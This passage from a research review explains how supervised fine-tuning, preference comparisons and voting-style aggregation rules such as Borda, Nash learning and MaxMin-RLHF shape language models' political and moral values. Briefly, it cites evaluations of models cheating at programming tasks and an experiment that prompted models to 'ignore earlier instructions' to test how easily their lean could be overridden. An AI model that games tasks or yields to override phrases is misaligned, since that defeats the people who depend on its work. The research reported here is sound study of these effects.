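Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see whether comparisons would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to reduce the difference substantially. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons.

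This is good evidence that the same comparisons can produce different reward models. It is weaker evidence about how much the choice of base model changes an assistant's values, because the tests used one-word answers. A preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on a long answer about taxes. The small Llama and Gemma had already gone through their developers' instruction tuning, so the gap in that experiment may not come from pretraining alone.

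### Values from supervised examples

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on political and moral topics through each stage of later training. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved copies during training. Each copy answered 550 questions, five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

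Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

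The models had mostly copied the examples. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the position. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to shape their views on immigration.

Supervised examples also seem to account for much of the safety behaviour of some large commercial models. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no reinforcement learning. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on tests of ethical dilemmas, unnecessary refusals, unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers hadn't expected this, and they don't claim that it holds for other model families.

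A developer can also use this stage to teach chosen values directly, without anyone comparing answers. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents saying that Gemini has certain traits, and then on artificial conversations in which it shows them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike the training data.

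The influence of a developer's instructions to annotators is much harder to isolate, because the labels reflect both the instructions and the annotators' own preferences, and a dataset normally contains only the labels. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same annotators different instructions and train a model on each set of labels.

### What ordinary comparisons add

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their supervised models on two popular preference datasets: Anthropic's public comparisons, and UltraFeedback, whose judgments came from a language model. They tried PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. They describe the resulting changes in the models' positions as minimal.

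That description fits only some of the results. With UltraFeedback, PPO raised support on climate change by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, which aren't small changes compared with the 0.38 from supervised training. On abortion, no method changed any position by more than 0.13.

The researchers attribute this to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take nearly the same position and differ more in style or length. Their explanation fits the audit by Obi and colleagues, who found the same values in the preferred and rejected answers in Anthropic's data.

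To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made comparisons in which the two answers clearly differed in values. A large Qwen model wrote both answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the researchers marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO not at all. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because supervised training had made opposition unlikely.

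Comparisons can greatly change a model's political positions if the compared answers differ in the right way, but the same comparisons can also have no effect. With PPO, a smaller KL coefficient allowed larger changes, so PPO's failure in the main test doesn't show that it can't change values.

Real datasets contain some pairs in which one answer fits a given value clearly better. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) found 4,000 such pairs for each of 49 values in public preference data, but had to drop other values for lack of examples. In an ordinary training run, such pairs are mixed with many others that are about something else.

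### Changing only the mix of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of training examples that came from each side of a disagreement. They chose American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they made 11 training sets, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

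They used these sets to train three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, and some then went through DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

On questions that the training data had covered in different words, the models leaned toward the majority more strongly than the data did, by an average of 5 to 14 percentage points depending on the model and the pair of groups. With an excess of 12 points, for example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would side with Democrats on 82% of the questions where it sided with either party. On questions that the data hadn't covered, the models usually leaned the same way as the data but less strongly.

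Supervised fine-tuning exaggerated the majority even without DPO or GRPO, so preference training isn't the only kind of training that does this. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last. It also shrank when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, as many current assistants do, although the models still followed the mix of opinions in the data.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether later training can undo an earlier political lean. They began with 11 versions of a Llama model that ranged from always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats. A second round of supervised training on roughly balanced data brought every version to an even balance. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. To undo a strong lean, DPO needed a clear majority of examples from the other party.

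If the same holds for real annotators, even a perfectly representative panel might not remove a bias that came from supervised examples. To remove it, the developer would need better examples or a panel biased in the opposite direction.

The order of training can also leave differences that a survey misses. The researchers told models with a Democratic lean to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer. Among models trained in two stages, this changed 39% of the relevant answers for those that were neutral after the first stage, 14% for those that already leaned Democratic, and 2% for those that leaned Republican.

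No annotators took part in this experiment. The researchers used each group's most common survey answer as its opinion, which hides disagreement within the group, and they tested only multiple-choice questions. Groups with different majorities often had similar spreads of opinion. The study therefore isolates the effect of the mix of opinions, but provides less evidence about what happens when individual people compare longer answers.

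### Comparisons that arrive through another model

Supervised examples can carry the effects of earlier comparisons, because the model that wrote them may itself have been trained on comparisons. The WildChat answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had been trained with RLHF. Part of the neutrality that Bhatia and colleagues attribute to supervised training may therefore come from the choices of OpenAI's annotators, or from OpenAI's instructions to them.

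Such a lean can pass from one model to another even through training examples unrelated to it. Liu and colleagues had models with known leans answer 5,000 questions from a test of mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards their teacher's lean in every combination of teacher model, group and test.

A model's values are hard to trace by reading its training data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from supervised data often works surprisingly poorly. A developer who finds no political content in a set of mathematics answers can't conclude that training on them has no political effect.

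### Changing only the annotators

The experiments so far used ready-made datasets, artificial answers or survey majorities. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected new judgments from known people and trained models on them.

The study had 1,095 participants, about half from the United States and half from Germany. Each rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias on a five-point scale, which gave 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different answers. The prompts all concerned gender and came from collections that include tests for harmful or biased output. A Vicuna model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and it was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy.

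Raters gave different scores to the same answer in about 85% of cases. Some of the disagreement was associated with raters' gender, politics and race. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on each group's ratings separately, with an equal number of ratings per group. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The differences between groups were:

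| Groups whose ratings trained the models | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant across the seven models. By comparison, training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 and raised emotional awareness by 0.083. The difference between women's and men's ratings is about a seventh of that drop in toxicity. The differences in emotional awareness are more than half of that gain, so the choice of annotators mattered a lot there relative to the effect of training.

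It is less clear that the models had learned different values. Liberals and White participants gave lower ratings for emotional awareness, and the models trained on their ratings scored higher on it. Stricter raters may teach a model more. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness. If its criteria are closer to those of liberals and White participants, the models trained on their ratings would score higher even if every model suited its own group equally well.

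The judge agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on 50 answers, according to the extended version of the paper. Random errors would largely cancel out over many answers, but a bias towards one group's standard wouldn't. Asking each group to rate all the trained models would have been a better test.

Much of the disagreement was within groups. Agreement about toxicity among the members of each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An experiment that compares one group with another can't show the effect of disagreement within groups.

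### Changing how the ratings are combined

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues combined the same participants' toxicity ratings in five ways and trained the seven models on each version. The changes in toxicity are from the paper, and the approximate numbers of labels are calculated from the experiment's design.

| How the ratings were combined | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 5,475 | −0.242 |
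| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings kept | About 260 | −0.039 |

The researchers report that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also gives about three times as many labels, and they describe no adjustment for this, although they equalised the groups in the first experiment. Full consensus did worst, but it had only about a twentieth as many labels as the full set.

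The row with one rater's score uses one rating per answer, which should contain roughly the same mix of opinions as the full set, but with less data. Training on it reduced toxicity by 0.096 less than training on the full set, a bigger gap than the 0.084 between majority voting and the full set. The amount of data could therefore explain the majority-voting gap, so the 53% figure isn't good evidence that majority voting does harm by silencing minorities.

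Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare because both give one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more. This is probably the study's best estimate of the effect of the combining rule itself, but the difference may have little to do with minority views. With about three raters and five possible scores, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. The label was then just one person's score, which would explain why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rater. An average contains less random error because it uses everyone's score, but it removes disagreement from the labels just as majority voting does.

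Other technical choices had effects of similar size or larger. Training on the five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, while reducing the scale to two options lowered it by 0.198, though the two-option version also left out neutral ratings and so had less data. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

Even the question participants answered mattered less than one might expect. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, not significantly less than the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness ratings. The models may have learned a general preference for kinder answers, which most people would share, rather than the details of either concept.

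These results also come from seven model versions that lacked the normal safety restrictions, so there was a lot of toxicity to remove. An assistant that had already learned from polite supervised examples would probably change much less.

### How large each influence is

We can't divide a model's values into percentages for each cause, because the effect of one cause depends on the others. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one answer to another. If the reference model gives that answer 50% of the time, training at β = 1 raises its probability to 80%. If the reference model already gives it 94% of the time, the same comparisons raise it to only 98%. The same preferences therefore add 30 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second.

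The experiments suggest that different kinds of value have different main causes. Supervised examples seem to matter most for positions on political topics such as immigration. Ordinary comparisons have a smaller and less predictable effect on these positions, mainly because they rarely offer a choice between two positions. Broad associations, such as whether love or freedom is the greatest thing, still depend noticeably on the base model after tens of thousands of comparisons.

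Comparisons most clearly affect the manner of an answer, including how rude or considerate it is. The Gemini result, in which supervised training alone produced most of the safety behaviour, is compatible with this because the two studies started with models that had been trained differently. Ratings can remove a lot of toxicity from a model that has never learned to avoid it, but a model already trained on good supervised examples has less left to learn.

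Annotators' identity had a measurable effect in the one experiment discussed here that varied it directly, but those annotators came from only two wealthy countries and judged only answers about gender. Groups that disagree more deeply, for instance about blasphemy, might produce larger differences if they could choose between answers that reflect their views.

The separate effect of the pooling rule is the least certain. The 0.071 difference concerns toxicity, which nearly everyone wants to reduce, and may come mostly from random error. It doesn't measure how often a different rule would change a model's answer about religion or abortion. To measure that, researchers would need to collect several judgments of each pair of clearly different answers and train copies of the same supervised model under each rule, using the same number of labels. People from each group, rather than another language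 model, could then judge the results.

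## Other ways to combine or separate preferences

Instead of using the Borda rule, developers could fit the same comparisons with a different loss, train for the benefit of the worst-off group, keep several reward models, or give different users different answers. Each option has drawbacks, partly because some reasonable requirements for a voting rule contradict one another.

### Arrow's theorem

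In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied it to RLHF. The theorem concerns four conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, the rule ranks A above B.
- **Independence:** the order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of C.
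- **Transitivity:** if the rule ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- **No dictator:** no single person's preferences always decide the result.

With three or more answers, no rule can meet all four conditions for every possible set of rankings. For example, a rule that follows the majority on each pair breaks transitivity when the majorities form a cycle, as with Ana, Bob and Carla's rankings of three colours.

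Calling every divided vote a tie can still produce contradictions. In the earlier example of five people and three colours, people disagree about red and blue and about blue and green, so both pairs would tie. Red and green should then tie too, but all five people prefer red to green. The Borda rule avoids these contradictions by giving up independence, which is why adding green could move red ahead of blue.

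Mishra concludes that no single voting rule is right for training a model democratically. Two developers whose annotators have the same preferences could get different models by using different rules. He therefore wants developers to disclose their rule in the documentation published with each model.

Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that respect for unanimous preferences can conflict with people's control over their private affairs. Suppose a chatbot could tell crude jokes to Ana, to Bob or to nobody. Ana would most like nobody to get them, then herself, then Bob. Bob would most like Ana to get them, then himself, then nobody. If Ana controls her own chats, "nobody" beats "Ana". If Bob controls his, "Bob" beats "nobody". Both prefer "Ana" to "Bob", so every option loses to another. The rankings in Mishra's own example, about how to describe a political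 party, don't conflict in this way.

The conflict over jokes arises because Ana and Bob each care about what the other gets. If each cared only about their own chats, separate settings would satisfy them. Sen's theorem is therefore a weaker objection to personalised models than to a single model for everybody.

### Whether RLHF is like an election

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and social choice theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that an annotator sees only a few pairs from endless possible answers, and that the reward model must also score answers nobody has judged. The paper adapts some of the classic conditions to this setting. Its version of unanimity, for example, covers unseen answers and people outside the annotator pool, and applies only when everyone's preference exceeds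 a chosen margin.

They think other conditions have no clear equivalent in RLHF. One is that an answer must win if a majority ranks it first, since RLHF is meant to produce scores rather than a single winner. But a policy trained with a small KL coefficient gives the top-scoring answer nearly every time, so it still matters which answer scores highest.

Dai and Fleisig also reject the idea that Arrow's theorem makes public input hopeless. Which conditions matter depends on the decision, and they cite an argument that the Borda count often works well but important moral decisions may need majority rule. This is a good reply to the most pessimistic reading of the theorem, but a developer choosing among three answers to one prompt still can't meet all four conditions.

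### How common majority cycles are

How often majority rule works depends on how rare majority cycles are. People can rank three answers in six ways, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* estimates that about 6% of the possible mixes of those rankings produce a cycle.

If at least three annotators rank the answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows, and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero. The same holds if some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

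These results probably overstate the practical problem, since real annotators don't rank answers at random. When most of them recognise the same factual errors, their rankings have a lot in common. A cycle may also involve only poor answers, and there can then still be a Condorcet winner. Cycles seem more likely to matter on questions of taste or politics, where several good answers appeal to different people.

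### Changing the loss

The simplest alternative keeps the same comparisons and the single reward but changes the loss. An and colleagues match several losses to voting rules. One of them approximates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. If $\Delta$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, each comparison adds

$$\sigma(-\Delta/\tau)$$

to the loss. For a small $\tau$, this is close to 1 when the reward model contradicts the annotator and close to 0 when it agrees. In the example of five people, the ranking blue, red, green contradicts four of their 15 pairwise preferences, while red, blue, green contradicts five. The Kemeny rule therefore puts blue first, as the majority does.

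The developer needs no new data, but this loss is harder to minimise than the logistic one. Its slope is almost zero for a pair that the reward model gets badly wrong, so training does little to correct the error. An and colleagues tested their losses only on synthetic preferences. The rule also fails independence, and it doesn't help the low-income students in the college chatbot example, because leaving out the grant contradicts only 20 comparisons, while mentioning it would contradict 80.

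### Serving the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, give its objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

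Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. Training optimizes the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest average reward, however small that group is. The developer must know which group each annotator belongs to, or infer the groups from the annotators' choices.

The objective also compares reward levels between groups, which users' choices between answers can't reveal. Suppose the reward models for the college chatbot learn the stakes assumed earlier, so that mentioning the grant lowers the reward for each high-income user by one unit and raises it for each low-income user by ten. If the answer without the grant scores zero for both groups, any mention of the grant makes the high-income users the worst-off group, so the policy never mentions it. The policy mentions the grant 9% of the time if each group's less preferred answer scores zero, and 91% of the time if each group's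 favourite does. All three zero points fit users' choices equally well, so the developer's choice among them largely determines how often the chatbot mentions the grant.

Mukherjee and colleagues focus instead on the problem that a small group supplies too few comparisons to train an accurate reward model. They repeated an earlier experiment on film reviews in which a simulated majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrank, and it served the two groups almost equally well only when that share was about 20%.

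Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns common features from everyone's comparisons, then learns how to weight them for each group. The error in a group's reward then depends mainly on the size of the whole dataset. In another test with film reviews, when the minority supplied 1% of the data, its average score rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Training on the true rewards gave 0.81.

On school mathematics problems, where the minority mostly wanted the model to ask guiding questions, its score at a 5% share rose from 0.14 to 0.29. But at 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better, probably because the minority then had enough data of its own. All the groups were simulated and the models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how well shared features would capture the disagreements of real communities.

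A developer can protect a group without giving it complete priority. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive policies that maximise average utility while limiting how much any person or group may lose. If high-income users may lose at most half a unit each, the college chatbot would mention the grant half the time, and average utility would rise by 0.6. The limit makes the compromise explicit, but someone has to set it, and the developer needs information about how strong people's preferences are.

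### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, drops the single score. Developers instead train a preference model that receives two answers and predicts how many people would prefer each one. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. If the two policies are identical, they split the votes evenly, so the best possible policy is one that no other policy beats on average. Developers approach it through self-play, in which the policy's answers compete against answers from versions of itself.

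Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that can choose at random among several answers. If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule always chooses it, so it chooses blue for the five people. For Ana, Bob and Carla, whose preferences form a cycle, it gives each colour a one-third chance.

If the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the lottery gives the answers different chances. In the earlier Paris example, romance beats art by 70% to 30%, art beats food by the same margin, and food beats romance by 60% to 40%. The lottery gives romance 40%, art 20% and food 40%. No answer beats this mixture on average. Against romance, for example, its losses when it picks art cancel its wins when it picks food. Adding exact copies of the food answer leaves food's total at 40%, whereas under the Borda rule such copies moved art into first place.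 But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the result.

To test this, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to name a colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. When trained on the five people's preferences, the standard RLHF model named red almost every time, and the model trained with a self-play method named blue. When trained on the cyclic preferences, the RLHF model named one arbitrary colour, while the self-play model named each colour about a third of the time. The results match the theory, but the experiment only tested one-word answers to a single prompt.

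### Why Nash learning limits distortion

The Borda rule and Nash learning use the same anonymous comparisons, but Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee for average utility. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set out a short version of the argument by Gölz and colleagues. Suppose a person gets utility $u$ from the Nash policy's answer and $v$ from an answer given by the policy with the highest average utility, both between 0 and 1. With choice sharpness η, the Nash answer's chance of winning minus its chance of losing satisfies

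$$2\sigma\big(\eta(u - v)\big) - 1 \;\le\; 2\eta\,(L u - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\eta}$$

The left side is at least zero on average across people and answers, because no policy beats the Nash policy. The average of $Lu$ is therefore at least as large as the average of $\ell v$, so the distortion is at most $L/\ell$. This ratio is the unavoidable distortion calculated earlier, about 2.53 at η = 5. The bound also holds with a KL penalty, if the Nash policy is compared with policies that stay at least as close to the reference model.

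Nash learning still loses information about how strongly people hold their preferences, and the bound grows without limit as people choose more reliably. It can also ignore a minority completely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* presents the method as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the college chatbot example, leaving out the grant is a Condorcet winner, so without a KL penalty the chatbot would never mention the grant, even if the majority were 51% instead of 80%.

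### Keeping several reward models

Instead of choosing between conflicting preferences during reward training, a developer can keep them in separate reward models. One way is to sort annotators into groups and fit a model to each. Another is pairwise calibration, which Halpern and colleagues describe as fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the recorded vote shares:

$$\sum_j w_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(y')\big] \;\approx\; P(y \succ y')$$

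$w_j$ is the weight of reward model $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the example of five people, two models can reproduce all three vote shares exactly, which no single reward could do. One model ranks red, green, blue and has a weight of 0.4, and the other ranks blue, red, green and has a weight of 0.6. Three equally weighted models can likewise reproduce Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle.

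The method doesn't need a record of who made which comparison, but as a result its reward models may not correspond to real people. As an earlier example showed, two annotators can produce the same vote shares whether one of them ranks answer A first or neither does. A policy that follows one annotator's ranking, chosen at random, would give answer A half the time in the first case and never in the second.

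The developer must also decide how to use the reward models, and Halpern and colleagues list several options. The system could show users several answers, combine them into a consensus statement, choose the policy that best fits a user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random. Random choice would show the grant information to a fifth of the college chatbot's users, much like preference matching. Showing both answers would reach every low-income student but would make the reply longer for everyone else.

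### Adapting to each user

Personalised methods estimate a reward for each user. Few people make enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch, so in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) learn common features from everyone's data and a short list of weights for each person. A new user needs only enough comparisons to estimate their own weights. When users can't provide even that many, Park and colleagues group them into clusters. Larger clusters provide more data for each reward model, but the model fits individual members less closely.

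Personalisation can help much more than any single policy when people want different things. If the college chatbot had access to users' incomes, it could mention the grant only to those with low incomes. Average utility would rise by 2 units, compared with 1.2 if it mentioned the grant to everyone.

But a user's earlier choices may be a poor guide to what they need. A low-income student who has always chosen shorter answers about homework might get a personalised model that leaves out the paragraph about the grant. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Someone who regularly prefers answers that cast doubt on vaccines could get more of them as personalisation improves.

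Dai and Fleisig suggest a useful boundary between preferences that a developer can personalise and judgments that must apply to all users. A developer can personalise tone and length, but not whether the model explains how to make a weapon, because that answer affects people other than the user. Developers would still need a rule for combining views on such questions.

### Groupwise learning

Brodkey and colleagues' method, groupwise learning from human feedback, falls between training one policy for everyone and training one for each user. The developer lists the groups in advance, and a person can belong to several. If no one belonged to more than one group, running Nash learning on each group would be enough. But a low-income student from a rural area may belong to two groups that would get different policies.

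The method keeps one probability distribution over answers for each group and answers each user from a weighted mix of the distributions for their groups. After each comparison, it updates the distributions and weights for the groups that include the annotator. The final policy is the average of the policies from all training rounds. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single distribution for that group. If a group's members share a favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

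Small groups require a lot of data. The main error term shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, so reaching the same error for a group that makes up 1% of users takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons from all users as it does for a group that includes everyone. The developer must also know which groups each user belongs to, both during training and when the model is in use.

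The main test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and compared six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with groupwise learning and 1.28 with Nash learning. A distortion of 1.28 means the group's best single distribution would have given it 28% more average utility.

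But an untrained policy that gave all four coffees equal probability did almost as well as groupwise learning, with a worst-group distortion of 1.12 compared with 1.08, and did better than Nash learning. The researchers also used a reserved sample of the ratings to choose groups, partly because their tastes differed, which makes it easier for a groupwise method to do well. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for groupwise learning, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for the untrained policy. Both tests used a short, fixed list of options, so they don't show that the method can train a language model to write new answers.

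The table applies the main methods to the grant example. It assumes that each method learns the preferences it needs without error and that there is no KL penalty.

| Method | Users who see the grant information | Average change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF or Nash learning | None | 0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, less preferred answer scores zero | 9% of each group | +0.11 |
| Calibrated reward models, one chosen at random | 20% of each group | +0.24 |
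| Average utility with a limit on losses | 50% of each group | +0.60 |
| MaxMin-RLHF, favourite answer scores zero | 91% of each group | +1.09 |
| Highest average utility with one policy | Everyone | +1.20 |
| Groupwise or personalised, incomes known | All low-income users, no others | +2.00 |

### When annotators gain by misreporting

These calculations assume that people report their preferences honestly, but under the Borda rule they can have a reason not to. In the example of five people, red beats blue by 7 points to 6. If two of blue's three supporters claim to rank red last instead of second, the totals become 6 for blue, 5 for red and 4 for green, and blue wins. To do the same in pairwise comparisons, those two supporters would only have to choose green over red whenever they were shown that pair.

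If all three of blue's supporters rank red last, red's two supporters can respond by claiming that green is their favourite. Green then wins with 7 points to 6 for blue and 2 for red, although all five people actually prefer red to green.

Nash learning doesn't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Suppose red is worth 1 to Ana, blue 0.8 and green 0. If everyone reports honestly, the group's preferences form a cycle and she gets 0.6 on average. If she claims to prefer blue to red, blue becomes the Condorcet winner and she gets 0.8.

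Dai and Fleisig think strategic voting is a less pressing problem for RLHF than for elections, because there are so many possible answers and the result is a set of scores. They cite research on a simpler kind of model, where about 10% of the people supplying data had to coordinate to change the output substantially. That is reassuring for a dataset with thousands of independent annotators, but less so for a pool like Anthropic's early one, in which a few people supplied most of the comparisons. Paid annotators may not care enough about the model to misreport their preferences, but organised users who rate a chatbot's political answers might.

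Wojtowicz and colleagues describe what a rule needs to make honesty the best strategy. Each person's report may only select from a menu of possible policies, and only other people's reports may change that menu. Following one randomly chosen person meets this requirement. So does a separate majority vote on each choice between two answers, if people's utilities depend on the answers' features in a simple additive way.

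However, neither rule accounts for how strongly people hold their preferences. In the grant example, the model would never mention the grant under a majority vote, and a randomly chosen person would favour mentioning it only 20% of the time. If the company instead asked people how much they cared and maximised the average, high-income users could claim to lose five units each rather than one. Mentioning the grant would then appear to lower average utility by 2 units, so the students would lose out again.

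Park and colleagues use charges to encourage honest reports, as some auctions do. Annotators say how strongly they favour each answer, and the method sets the charge for each report so that they don't benefit from exaggerating. This can preserve information about how strongly people feel, but assumes that they weigh the result against the charge in a simple way. If the charge is money, it matters more to a low-income student than to a wealthy one. Another method, Median-of-MLEs, works directly on noisy comparisons but only approximately removes the incentive to misreport.

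### Public input to written principles

People can also vote on general principles instead of comparing answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result.

OpenAI calls its work in this area collective alignment. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to judge model answers and compared their views with its Model Spec, the written rules for how its public models should behave. OpenAI changed some of the rules in response, but it decided which of the participants' views to adopt.

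Principles are easier for the public to read and debate than a reward model, but a vote on each principle doesn't settle conflicts between them. Suppose 90% of people approve of "keep answers short" and 90% approve of "tell people about help they may be entitled to". Both go into the constitution, and they conflict when a student asks the college chatbot about planning for college. The two votes don't show which principle people would put first there.

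In training with AI feedback, the model that grades the answers makes that decision each time, and the developer chooses that model and writes its instructions. The public could also vote on an order of priority, but a fixed order may give bad results in unusual cases. Asking people about specific conflicts would help, but it would bring back the problem of combining their preferences when they disagree about particular answers.

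### Use by developers

Little public evidence shows which of these methods developers use in their products. Assistants with user accounts already adapt to custom instructions and remembered details, as Brodkey and colleagues note, but a model can do this by reading the information in its prompt, without a personalised reward. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose so little about how they use comparisons that outsiders can't tell whether they use Nash learning, group-specific rewards or something unpublished. The disclosure that Mishra proposed in 2023 would show which methods they use without revealing any annotator's identity.
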